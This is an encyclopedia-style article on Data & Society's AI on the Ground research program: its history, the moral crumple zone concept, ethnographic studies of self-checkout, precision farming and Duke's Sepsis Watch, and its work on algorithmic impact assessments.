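# AI on the Ground: Data &amp; Society's research program on AI in use

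## How the program began, who has led it and how it works

AI on the Ground is a research program at Data & Society, an independent nonprofit institute in New York that studies the social effects of automation and data-based technologies. Its researchers use interviews, observation and other social-science methods to study what happens when artificial intelligence (AI) is used in workplaces, public agencies and private life. Data & Society says it opened in 2014 with 12 fellows and a borrowed meeting room. By 2020 it had a team of 50, and AI on the Ground was one of its four research tracks, alongside media manipulation, labor and health.

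The program treats AI as part of a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, institutions and habits through which it works. *AI in Context* (2019), by Alexandra Mateescu and Madeleine Clare Elish, gives an example from a supermarket self-checkout. One of the two put a bunch of bananas on the scanner, and the right product and price came up at once. She took this for machine vision, but a cashier had seen the bananas and keyed in the code from her own workstation. Mateescu and Elish use the term "human infrastructure" for the people whose work an automated system needs to function properly.

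Ethnography is research that observes and interviews people in their own setting to learn how they act and why. An ethnographer might go to a store, stand near the self-checkout machines for a shift, note each time a cashier steps in, and ask afterwards what had gone wrong. On the program's page, Data & Society says *AI on the Ground* starts from the organized settings in which people design, build, buy and use AI, rather than from abstract principles or a ready-made list of harms. The researchers study how organizations change when AI arrives and how to hold its makers and users accountable. They also work with practitioners and the public on tools for understanding AI's effects.

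### The forerunner, 2014–2018

The program grew out of an earlier project, the Intelligence and Autonomy initiative. In September 2014 Data & Society announced that the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation would fund two years of work on "intelligent systems", meaning automated systems that assess data and exercise control in place of human managers. The project built on a pilot funded by Microsoft. The definition covered systems in financial markets, warfare, medicine, transport and social networks, and the project's premise was that these had enough in common to study as a single class. Tim Hwang, a fellow of the institute who had worked on social-media bots and on automation in the law, headed the project. Elish, a cultural anthropologist, was his main collaborator and later led the initiative.

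Hwang's plan for the first year had three parts: historical case studies of how governments had regulated early intelligent systems, a library of good design practices, and simulation exercises to bring out conflicts over policy. Most of the plan produced results. Elish and Hwang published a history of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots in February 2015. Their booklet *An AI Pattern Language* (2016), based on interviews with people working in the AI industry, catalogued the social problems they faced and the habits they had developed in response. Data & Society's *Intelligence and Autonomy* page also lists research on Uber, including an argument that customer ratings could indirectly lead to discrimination against drivers. In an October 2018 interview with SFMOMA, the San Francisco art museum, Hwang described the project's approach as anthropological, in that it examined how people think about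 AI and how that shapes their dealings with it.

In July 2017 a second grant narrowed the subject. Data & Society was one of nine organizations to receive money from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and others had started that January with $27 million. The institute promised ethnographic studies of systems that depend on human labor, and an account of why that labor so often goes unseen. *AI in Context* came out of this grant.

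### The moral crumple zone

The initiative's best-known idea, the "moral crumple zone", came out of a forum it held on 24 and 25 March 2015. The organizers had commissioned short stories about future intelligent systems in medicine, labor, urban design and warfare, to give scholars and technologists from different fields a common subject to debate. According to Data & Society's account of the *intelligence and autonomy forum*, participants came to share the term as a name for what happens to the "human in the loop", who supervises an automated system and ends up liable when it fails. Elish and Hwang used the term in an essay for the news site Quartz that July. Elish then developed the idea in a paper for We Robot, a conference on robotics and law, and posted the paper online in April 2016 as *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016).

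The metaphor comes from cars, whose crumple zones deform in a crash to protect the driver. In the journal version of the paper, Elish (2019) describes the reverse, in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the moral and legal blame for its failure and so protects the technology's reputation. This may happen by accident or on purpose. Elish distinguishes it from ordinary scapegoating because the blame follows from how organizations have built, certified and described the system, whether or not anyone is looking for a culprit.

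Elish's earliest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because a valve had been closed since a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct gauge of the water level in the steam generator. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they believed there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had kept the reactor running, yet a *Los Angeles Times* headline less than two weeks after the accident attributed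 it mainly to human error. Even the presidential commission, which called the underlying problems systemic, wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, is the case closest to present-day automation. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a valid speed the autopilot could not work, and the Airbus switched to a mode in which its computers no longer prevented a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air too steeply. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Eventually the angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could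 feel through the controls what the other was doing. French investigators listed the frozen sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the crew's training and responses among the causes. American news reports led with the pilots' loss of "cognitive control" and mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew of the icing fault and had begun to replace the part.

Aviation law shows how shared control can lead to misplaced blame. The autopilot flies most of the route, and in 1986 an expert promised newspaper readers that the computers of the new Airbus A320 would protect them from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Yet a US federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. Regulators certify the autopilot as software and count it as working correctly so long as it leaves the pilot a specified time to take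 over. But people are bad at taking over in an emergency, because their attention drifts and their skills fade while the machine does the flying. No certificate covers an accident that arises in the handover itself. The autopilot has met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed. In Elish's words, "While control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly." She notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, and does not conclude that airlines should automate less.

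The argument applied to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle, while a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Two months later federal investigators reported that Uber's software had failed to recognize the pedestrian. They also reported that the Volvo's own safety features, which might have stopped the car in time, were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

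This case is also the hardest to fit to the concept, because the driver had not been watching the road and, according to police, had been streaming a television show. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats her as plainly negligent but still finds the outcome troubling, because she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. She pleaded guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. The paper considers it unjust to blame an operator who does not meet the conditions for moral responsibility. An operator who does may deserve some of the blame, though hardly all of it. Calling someone a "moral crumple zone" therefore requires showing, case by case, how much that person could have known and done.

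Elish accepts that not every automated system produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands in a certain rapid sequence. Newspapers blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish offers several reasons for this. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the fault; the technicians could not see that anything was wrong; and the machine did not work as designed, whereas in her view the systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 did. She expects crumple zones mainly where an accident is sudden and heavily publicized. These conditions are plausible, but she drew them from a handful of famous accidents chosen to illustrate the point, and they don't show how often the wrong person is blamed.

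Experiments have produced a more serious objection. Elish relies in part on a general tendency, described by historians of technology, to overrate machines and underrate people. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) reports three studies in which participants judged crashes of cars under the shared control of two drivers, human or machine. Participants gave the machine drivers substantial blame, often as much as they gave humans in the same role, though they blamed the machine less when both drivers had made a mistake. Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, found the opposite effect to the one Elish describes. Their participants exchanged messages with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers and who steered the conversation towards or away from agreement. Some used an ordinary messaging app, and others used one that suggested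 AI-written replies. When the conversation went badly, participants assigned the AI responsibility that they would otherwise have assigned to their partner.

So people have no fixed habit of blaming the nearest person. The experiments test Elish's account of institutions less well, because no participant had read a police chief's statement or a company's press release, and no certification rule had already cleared the machine. A failed chat is also very different from a plane crash. Researchers still find the concept useful. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies it to a case in which a medical chatbot recommends a harmful drug and the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake is blamed.

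### A new name and three directors

Intelligence and Autonomy became AI on the Ground around the end of 2018. Data & Society still used the initiative's old name in its *Annual Report 2017–2018*, which covers the year to May 2018 but mentions a publication from autumn 2018. The same report called the wider research track "Social Impacts of AI". On 4 February 2019, Elish announced *AI in Context* (2019) to a mailing list of scholars and signed as "Research Lead" of the "AI on the Ground Initiative". In its report for June 2018 to December 2019, Data & Society gave the track its present name and Elish the title of program director.

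Elish, who co-founded the program under its new name, still had that title on SNF Nostos' speaker page for *Madeleine Elish*, written for a 2020 conference. MIT Sloan later called the post her previous job. She moved to Google, where her current position is slightly unclear. The heading of Data & Society's page on *Madeleine Clare Elish* lists her as head of evaluations for responsible development and innovation at Google DeepMind, but the biography below it lists her as head of responsible AI for Google Cloud. The heading is probably more recent, because another of the institute's pages on *Madeleine Clare Elish* has the same biography without that heading.

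Jacob Metcalf, a philosopher by training, led the program after her. An undated Data & Society staff list gives his title as program director, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile of *Jacob Metcalf* describes essentially the same role. He studies how people affected by AI can gain some power over how companies and agencies measure and document its consequences, a subject that became a large part of the program's work. Data & Society's page on *Jacob Metcalf* says he is now an affiliate of the institute and the founder and chief operating officer of Eloso Intelligence.

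The current director is Ranjit Singh, previously a senior researcher on the team. He wrote his doctoral dissertation at Cornell on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, and now studies how AI tools change reasoning and standards of evidence in the sciences, according to Data & Society's page on *Ranjit Singh*. The institute's biographies of the three directors give no dates for either handover.

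### What interviews and observation can establish

All three directors have worked mainly with qualitative evidence, and its strengths and limits show in everything the program has published. In the banana story, one conversation at one checkout was enough to establish that a person, not the machine, was recognizing the fruit, and that an observant customer could miss this. A single case like this can refute the claim that a system runs by itself. Interviews and observation can also recover the order in which things happen, the workarounds that manuals leave out, and the reasons people give for using or not using a tool.

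Interviews and observation cannot show how common or how large an effect is. Mateescu and Elish did 15 interviews and about 10 hours of observation for *AI in Context* in the winter and spring of 2018. They spoke to visitors at a farm machinery show in Kentucky and to unionized workers and managers at grocery stores in Los Angeles. Farmers who travel to a machinery show may be keener on new equipment than those who stay at home, and unionized cashiers may work under different conditions from others. Nobody could calculate from this material what share of American supermarkets depend on hidden labor, how many hours it takes up, or whether the machines caused a cut in staff. That would take a survey of a representative sample, payroll records, or a comparison of similar stores with and without the machines. People also misremember and leave things out in interviews. Observation is a check on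 this, but people may behave differently when someone is watching.

The institute recommended qualitative methods for understanding "what, how, and why" when it described a workshop on them in its *Annual Report 2017–2018*. Its researchers have also been critical of quantitative work. In *Situating methods in the magic of Big Data and AI*, Elish and danah boyd (2018) argued that machine learning needed firmer grounding in method and that its practitioners should free it from cycles of hype and fear.

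### Funding and independence

boyd, who founded Data & Society and was president of its board in these years, was also a researcher at Microsoft Research. Microsoft paid for the pilot of the Intelligence and Autonomy initiative, Microsoft Research helped to fund the initiative itself, and the company was among the institute's supporters in the year to May 2018. An institute that studies what technology companies do with AI thus took money from one of the largest of them while an employee of that company led its board.

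The institute's reply is its published statement of independence, which it still uses. In it, Data & Society promises to refuse any funding that would affect its ability to work free of outside interference, and to protect the independence of its researchers and fellows in both their ideas and their own funding arrangements. It also publishes its tax filings and audited accounts every year. Its lists of supporters for 2018 and 2019 do not include Microsoft, although the 2018 list includes the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft and other technology companies founded.

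Accounts of this kind let outsiders see who paid. It is much harder to see whether the money influenced the choice of subjects, and a researcher can avoid a topic without anyone having interfered. The forerunner's best-known studies dealt with Uber, Airbus, Tesla, Google and a nuclear power station. None examined a Microsoft product, so they are a poor test of how the policy would hold if a study did.

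## Studies of farms, grocery stores and a hospital

In *AI in Context*, published on 30 January 2019, Mateescu and Elish argued that people integrate a technology into their existing work and relationships. They preferred "integrate" to the more common "deploy", a military term that suggests someone can simply drop a machine into place. They also argued that automation reconfigures jobs more than it replaces workers, because it changes the tasks, pace and skills of the jobs that remain. They based the first claim mainly on family farms and the second mainly on supermarkets.

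### Farms

The farms grew crops such as corn and soybeans in the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic states. The technology was precision agriculture, in which sensors, GPS-equipped harvesters and software record how each part of a field performs, so that the farmer can vary the fertilizer or pesticide from one patch to the next. Vendors promised higher yields at lower cost, but farmers first had to calibrate the equipment and learn to interpret the data. Many lacked broadband, and some might have to rearrange fields to fit the machines, or barns and silos to give the sensors a clear reading. One Indiana farmer wanted to spend more time in the fields but was worth more to the business in front of a computer. On a North Dakota farm, a man in his early 20s was happy to have a screen in the tractor, but his uncle, who owned the farm, found it "mentally fatiguing".

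Confusing deployment with integration can also distort the statistics. An industry analyst told Mateescu and Elish that most John Deere equipment came with precision software already installed, whether or not anyone used it. Some farmers collected data and left it on the machine.

Farmers bore most of the risk when a product disappointed. They can test a new tool only about once a year, and the weather changes between tests, so they may never learn whether the tool raised their yield. A large operation can afford a few failures, and even a 0.25% gain in yield may earn it a huge sum. A small farm earns less from the same kind of investment. A representative of an agrochemical company complained that Silicon Valley firms often "don't know corn plants from oak trees". This was an established supplier's view of newcomers, but farmers distrusted the newcomers too and could at least decline to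 buy.

### Grocery stores

Cashiers had almost no say in the technology they worked with. Although self-checkout does not use machine learning, Mateescu and Elish studied it because they thought it was typical of the piecemeal way stores adopt new systems. The cashier who typed in the code for the bananas is their example of human infrastructure, but the job involved much more than that. At a busy Ralphs supermarket in Los Angeles, they watched an employee they call Lisa supervise six machines, which was about as many as she could handle. Customers who got stuck often froze instead of asking for help, so Lisa had to notice this from their posture and step in, usually for something as simple as pointing out the "Credit" button.

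A sales manager said that stores usually wanted their most experienced cashiers on self-checkout, partly because an inattentive cashier would let customers leave with unscanned goods. Some cashiers had taught themselves to repair the machines because managers were reluctant to call a technician. One of them, Luis, regularly unjammed the cash dispensers, although this was not in his job description.

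Managers and cashiers disagreed about what the self-checkout machines were for. A store manager said they freed cashiers to do other useful work. A cashier said the company had cut staff at the front and deliberately let the lines grow until frustrated customers used the machines. A few interviews are not enough to establish what the company intended. But higher management typically set quotas for self-checkout, and one store was trying to reach 30% of shoppers, so the machines' use was not driven by customer demand alone.

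A newer system let customers scan goods in the aisles with a phone or a handheld device. At a supermarket owned by Kroger, the device often showed an error and a message that help was on the way. The employee might get the request late and with an imprecise location, and by then the customer had often wandered off. Walmart tried a similar system in more than 100 stores in 2018 and dropped it within months because too few customers used it. A retailer can end such an experiment when it likes, but until then its employees have to deal with the annoyed customers.

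Retailers had generally accepted losses from theft at the machines as inevitable. The researchers had wrongly guessed that stores would hold attendants liable for the thefts, which would have made the attendants something like moral crumple zones.

### Are jobs changed or lost?

The claim that automation does not replace workers has weaker support than the account of what cashiers do. Mateescu and Elish note that the number of cashiers in the United States rose after self-checkout arrived, citing press articles from 2015 and 2016. They compare this with the arrival of cash machines, when each bank branch employed fewer tellers but banks opened more branches, so the total number of tellers grew.

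But in that example machines did replace tellers within each branch, and the expansion of banking hid the loss. A rising total does not show how many cashiers stores would have employed without self-checkout. The report's own evidence also points to some replacement. The machines made it easier for stores to cut total hours and rely on part-timers, which replaces some labor even if a store dismisses nobody.

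"Reconfigure, not replace" therefore describes the remaining jobs well, but it is not an established rule about employment. Extending it to today's AI is especially risky. Self-checkout has customers do the scanning and leaves an attendant to help them, while software that does the whole task may leave much less for anyone to do. Employers may respond by hiring fewer beginners, which a study of current employees would miss.

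A common objection is that human infrastructure is a passing stage that better machines will end. A 2016 report from the consulting firm Accenture, for example, treated the period when farmers were "overwhelmed by data" as an awkward phase before the technology came together. Mateescu and Elish reply that earlier promises to eliminate labor repeatedly led to new work that was unpaid, invisible or undervalued, and that even a temporary phase affects the people working through it. That is a good reason to pay and protect attendants now, but it leaves open whether stores will still need them in ten years. Some work does disappear for good, since by Mateescu and Elish's own account, barcode scanners ended the need for cashiers to memorize prices.

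### How Sepsis Watch worked

Elish's next major case was a hospital tool for sepsis that did use machine learning. Sepsis is an abnormal response to infection that can cause organs to fail, and it is the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States. Doctors can treat it if they catch it early, but its symptoms are easy to mistake for something else. At Duke University's main hospital in North Carolina, about one in five admitted patients developed sepsis, and about one in ten of those died during their stay.

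An earlier warning system there had failed. For some high-risk patients it produced more than 100 pop-up alerts a day, and staff canceled 86% of the notifications. In 2016 a group of front-line physicians proposed a new attempt, which became Sepsis Watch and went live in the emergency department in November 2018. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe how it worked:

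1. When a patient arrives, the system takes data from her electronic health record, including her medical history, vital signs and laboratory results.
2. Every hour a deep learning model estimates the risk that she will meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. Every five minutes a separate check looks at whether she already meets them.
3. Her details appear on an iPad, in red if her risk score is above 60% and in black if she already meets the criteria.
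4. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team, which gives extra help with patients who may be deteriorating, checks the iPad and telephones the physician in charge of her care.
5. The physician decides whether to treat her for sepsis. The nurse has no authority to diagnose or treat it independently.
6. If the physician decides to treat, the nurse uses the app to follow the treatment until it is complete. Duke Health says that timers start for the steps due within three and six hours.

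The clinicians who helped design the system cared at least as much about follow-up as about the prediction. They believed that most failures happened because nobody followed up, and the national treatment standard required dozens of steps within six hours. They also expected only about 20% of patients with a red score to have sepsis, which is one reason the team wanted a nurse to screen the alerts.

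### Trust without an explanation

The model produced scores without explanations. Many experts consider interpretability, or understanding how a model reaches its output, essential for trust in medical AI, but the Duke team gave it a low priority. Experts disagree about what counts as sepsis and do not fully understand how it develops, so there was no agreed explanation for the model to match. The recommended treatment is the same whatever the cause. Doctors also rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how the tests work. On Duke's past records, the team's neural network caught more cases early than any method the team compared it with.

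The team tried to earn trust by testing the model locally and involving the people who would use it. They trained it on Duke's own patients because models developed at one hospital often do badly at another. Clinicians chose the data and reviewed patient charts to set the 60% threshold. The team then tested the model on six months of later emergency visits. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it ranked the sepsis patient higher about 94% of the time. It still raised many false alarms because most emergency patients do not have sepsis. For three months before the launch, a few clinicians used the system while it was still silent. Nurses received a one-page sheet, patterned after a drug label, with warnings that the model did not explain its scores and should not be used in intensive care without further evaluation. The team also registered a trial in advance, set up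 an outside safety board and discussed turning the system off if care did not improve.

This account convincingly explains how staff came to trust the tool at a hospital where they knew the people who had built it, but it does not show that they could do without explanations. Dina Sarro, who co-led the rapid response nurses, said in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that when doctors asked why a patient needed attention, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm". Nurses began reading the patient's chart before they called so that they could present the full clinical picture, a step the designers had not planned. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that clinical decisions need a justification even if model outputs do not, and that getting from an output to a justified decision takes significant labor. The nurses supplied that justification, but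 they did so with medical arguments about the patient, which may have had little to do with why the model gave her a high score.

Elish wrote this paper with the tool's developers, which gave her unusual access. The paper discloses this arrangement. Foundations paid for Data & Society's part of the research, while Duke Health paid for the tool. But the developers had an interest in the tool's reputation, and a company called Cohere Med licensed the model in July 2019, according to the information sheet. The description of the workflow is probably very reliable, but the judgment that the approach succeeded comes from a team assessing its own work.

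### Hierarchy, tact and repair work

Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins focused more on the nurses in a separate report for Data & Society, *Repairing Innovation* (2020). The fieldwork at Duke included 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators, and more than 30 hours of observation. Elish and Watkins argue that a new technology disrupts routines and relationships, and that somebody has to mend these before it can work properly. They call this "repair work". Royer (2020), in a summary of the report, explains that repair work includes inventing new practices, so the workplace does not simply go back to how it was.

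Sepsis Watch most obviously disrupted the hierarchy at Duke. Attending physicians normally evaluate patients and diagnose sepsis, but now nurses were phoning them to say a patient might have it. The two groups worked in different parts of the hospital and often did not know each other, and the nurses had not seen the patients they were calling about. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* that one nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" The physicians did not see the app and encountered it only through the nurses' calls.

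Many of them didn't welcome it. In *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018), an emergency doctor had said that sepsis was "always on the front burner", and the hospital's leaders agreed. But many emergency physicians were busy with broken bones and severe mental illness and did not think Duke had a sepsis problem. Some found the calls a nuisance.

The nurses responded tactfully. They learned the physicians' schedules and asked how they were doing to gauge their mood, according to Data & Society. Head nurses held pizza parties to win over their colleagues. Hao reports that the nurses also decided to discuss several high-risk patients in a single daily call, when the physicians were least busy. A daily call is surprising because sepsis patients at Duke developed the condition on average about two hours after admission. If nurses did hold back urgent cases, keeping the physicians happy may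 have delayed care for some patients. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026) criticizes earlier theories for blaming such problems on design and neglecting how users' own actions may contribute to them.

Elish and Watkins want hospitals to recognize this work as part of innovation. In a passage that Data & Society quotes, they argue that the field of AI values invention and theory, "typically elite and masculine forms of work", and overlooks the daily effort of making a system function. Duke recognized some of this effort by creating a full-time position for someone to work with the nurses and the other departments involved. Sendak (2020) calls the investment needed to build trusting relationships significant.

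### Did patients benefit?

Hospital managers told Elish and Watkins that Sepsis Watch had "dramatically improved" care, and Hao reported a large drop in deaths based on similar anecdotes. HIMSS, a health technology association, says the program reduced Duke's sepsis mortality rate by 31%. HIMSS also credits its own model for hospital record systems with guiding the program, so it is not a neutral source.

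Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show that the tool saved lives. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis and 10 die. If a new tool leads it to diagnose 45 more patients with mild cases, who would all have recovered anyway, the death rate falls by 31% although the same 10 people die. Treatment may also have improved for other reasons. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists the registered study as completed and describes it as an observation of the system's use on all adult patients, so it had no comparison group treated at the same time without the tool.

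Elish and Watkins wondered whether any improvement came from the model or from the nurses' calls, which kept sepsis in the physicians' minds. The calls are a plausible explanation because Sepsis Watch combined a deep learning model with a simple check for patients who already met the criteria, a phone call, and a system for tracking treatment. If the clinicians were right that most failures came from not following up, the calls and the tracking could have helped a lot even with a mediocre model. A hospital could test this by having nurses call about patients flagged by the simple check in some weeks, and adding the model's predictions in others. If patients did equally well in both, the model would be contributing little.

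Studies of other warning systems make a benefit at Duke more plausible. Scientific American reported that trial results for TREWS, a sepsis program clinicians used in more than 760,000 patient encounters, suggested earlier diagnosis and lower mortality. In Toronto, researchers found that the CHARTWatch tool reduced unexpected hospital deaths by 26%. One of them, Muhammad Mamdani, said in the University of Toronto's *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent* that the study had evaluated "the entire AI solution". That is the right way to find out whether patients are better off, but it doesn't show whether the software would work at another hospital without the nurses.

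Sepsis Watch was still in use at Duke in 2020, two years after its launch. Elish told Hao that building it for one department had been key to its success, and that she did not think a hospital could simply roll out a tool developed somewhere else. She saw keeping this local fit at a larger scale as the next problem to solve.

### Health workers in India

The nurses at Duke had advantages that many people in similar positions lack. Two of them helped design the system, the team trained them individually, and managers changed the workflow after hearing their complaints. *From Care Labor to Data Labor* (Goswami, 2025), an essay in Data & Society's series "Democratizing AI for the Global Majority", describes workers in a much weaker position, India's Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs). More than a million women work as ASHAs, visiting homes to support pregnant women and children. They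 earn up to $100 a month, and the government does not recognize them as formal employees.

ASHAs increasingly have to enter health data into phone apps. Sunita Rani, a union leader, told Goswami that ASHAs in the northern state of Haryana have "as many apps as there are diseases". They pass the data on to a more senior health worker and do not know what happens to it after that. Some have to walk around to find a signal, and young women seen with phones may face harassment. The apps in the essay collect records but do not make predictions, so the essay is about the labor that supplies data, not an AI system in use.

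Like the nurses, ASHAs depend on trust. Women tell them about domestic violence and other matters they would not discuss with a doctor, and Goswami fears that constant record-keeping will damage these relationships. Because ASHAs handle the phone numbers and records of thousands of people, some have already been accused of helping scammers who trick victims into revealing one-time passwords. Many ASHAs in Haryana are asking for training in digital skills, partly to protect themselves. Conditions varied across the three states Goswami visited. Maharashtra had digitized less than Haryana, while people in Kerala understood the value of their data and chose to trust their ASHAs with it.

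Other reporting suggests the training problem is widespread. In December 2024, officials in the state of Bihar found that workers had not uploaded health data for nearly 20 million people, according to New Lines Magazine's *India's Digital Health Push Is Overworking Its Front-Line Women*. The ASHAs cited poor training and technical support.

At Duke, nurses who disliked part of the process could take it to a committee with the power to change it. *Power surveillance and the limits of resistance* (2026), an ethnographic study of ASHAs, finds that orders from above, insecure incomes and routine surveillance leave them little power to refuse new tasks. Their extra work allows the health system to keep running without reform.

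## Holding companies and public agencies to account

Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone explained how blame can land on someone with little control over a machine. From about 2020, the program's researchers turned from studying how people work with AI to studying which people and institutions should take responsibility for it, and what would make them do so.

### Ethics owners

The search for accountability began inside technology companies. *Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020) describes employees whose job is to turn public criticism of a company into new practices within it. The title comes from Silicon Valley usage, where to "own" a project is to be responsible for it across several departments.

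An earlier paper on ethics owners, *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019), drew on interviews with 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or large office in California. Fifteen were team leaders or senior staff with some responsibility for ethics, and two were outspoken employees who supervised nobody. Most had a background in computer science. By May 2020 Moss and Metcalf had interviewed dozens of ethics owners, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf*.

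One of the 17 worked for a company that sells software to other businesses. She gave conference talks, ran closed workshops for fellow ethics owners and reviewed her company's products. She also tried to turn the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for rejecting clients.

Ethics owners had to persuade coworkers who were rewarded for other things. One told Metcalf and colleagues that companies rewarded staff for revenue, product launches and clicks. When ethics owners met, they nearly always discussed how to get some measure of ethics into annual performance reviews. Another informant said that ethics "never makes you money" but "can save you a lot of money". That argument works when a product might cause a scandal or a lawsuit, but it is much weaker when a harmful product is profitable and legal. Moss and Metcalf likewise found that ethics owners could more easily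 win changes that limit harm than changes that benefit users. Companies also had data only on their users, so ethics owners could say little about how a product affected anyone else.

Metcalf had a stake in the field, since Stanford HAI describes him as a co-founder of the consulting firm Ethical Resolve. But independent researchers later reached a similar conclusion. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics in industry and found that they had little authority over products. They made progress by presenting ethics as preparation for regulation or as quality control, which left out problems that fit neither description. If the prospect of regulation was one of their best arguments, much of their progress depended on people outside the company.

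### An actor and a forum

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), by Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Ranjit Singh, Elish and Metcalf, is about that outside pressure. It uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor, such as a company, has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a company that audits itself voluntarily is not accountable, however honest the audit, because the actor and the forum are the same. A critical newspaper investigation is not enough either, because journalists can embarrass a company but cannot order it to change.

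The five authors wanted to know whether algorithmic impact assessments could do better. An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of an automated system's likely or actual effects, used to hold its makers or users to account. Governments already required similar studies for construction projects and for the handling of personal data. The authors compared five established kinds of assessment and found ten components in all of them. One of their examples is a 2014 plan by the company Anadarko Petroleum to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming:

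| Component | What it settles | The Wyoming gas wells |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Which law or accepted norm stands behind the assessment | Federal environmental law |
| Actor and forum | Who must explain, and to whom | Anadarko; the Bureau of Land Management |
| Catalyzing event | What triggers the assessment | An application to drill on federal land |
| Time frame | Whether it happens before or after the project | Before the permit |
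| Public access | Who can read it | The bureau published it |
| Public consultation | Who can contribute | Anyone could comment |
| Method | How assessors collect and weigh evidence | Fieldwork, and comparison with a smaller project and with no project |
| Assessors | Who does the work | Consultants whom Anadarko hired |
| Impacts | What they measure | Changes to air, soil, water, wildlife and historic sites |
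| Harms and redress | What happens about the damage | Steps to reduce it; lawsuits if the assessment was inadequate |

Each component can fail. For instance, a forum may lack the power to demand changes, or an assessment may come too late to affect the design. Canada's assessment for government systems is an electronic questionnaire that produces a risk score. Critics objected that yes-or-no answers do not show how officials reached them. Canada's defense department also decided it did not need to assess a hiring system, because the system did not make the final decision about a candidate.

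### Impacts are not the same as harms

*Assembling Accountability* mainly argues that an "impact" is something assessors choose to measure, and that it can miss the harm people suffer. If a hiring algorithm makes more errors about women than about men, the impact is the difference in error rates, while the harm is that a woman unfairly loses a job. An assessment needs measurable impacts because a forum cannot easily act on a vague complaint, but somebody has to decide which harms to measure and how.

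Facebook's assessment in Myanmar shows that a company can assess its impact without being held accountable for it. More than half a million Rohingya had fled the country, and critics accused Facebook of helping spread the hatred behind the violence. In 2018 the company hired the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility, which interviewed about 60 people in Myanmar. Its report covered effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression, but did not use the word "refugee" or directly acknowledge the genocide. No outside body could require Facebook to act on the findings.

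Even careful assessors can miss a harm. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a screening tool to help its staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The tool estimates how likely it is that a child with a similar history will become the subject of a major investigation or enter foster care within a year. It therefore predicts what the authorities will do, which is only a rough guide to whether someone is hurting the child. One team tested the tool's accuracy across racial groups, and two ethicists assumed that a high score would mostly bring families help. But the scholar Virginia Eubanks talked to families and found a harm that no accuracy test would have revealed: some avoided asking for help because it would create records that might count against them. The five authors nevertheless call the county's process exemplary, and they conclude that no single measure can settle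 what a system's impact is.

A related problem, which they call the "specification dilemma", is that a system can do harm even when it works exactly as intended. Police may arrest the wrong person because of a mistaken face match, and a more accurate algorithm would make that less likely. But if people stay away from a protest because they fear that cameras will recognize them, greater accuracy makes the harm worse.

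### Cost and enforcement

Assessments of this kind can be expensive. An environmental assessment may need biologists, archaeologists and chemists, and the authors acknowledge that a wider range of methods costs more. They also want assessors to pay some of the people they consult. An agency without money or staff may skip an assessment that the law requires.

Enforcement is difficult too. A regulator can easily check whether a company has filed a form, but whether it has consulted enough of the right people is open to argument. *Assembling Accountability* makes this harder because it doesn't recommend any particular arrangement of the ten components. It says affected communities should help decide the arrangement, which is not an answer a legislator can write into a bill.

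They respond to the concern about cost by saying that not every algorithm needs an assessment, since software that alphabetizes a list is very different from software that decides who gets a job. Data & Society, which later set up a lab to test assessments, says in its guide to the method that even organizations without large technical teams can assess a system through focused conversations with the people it will affect.

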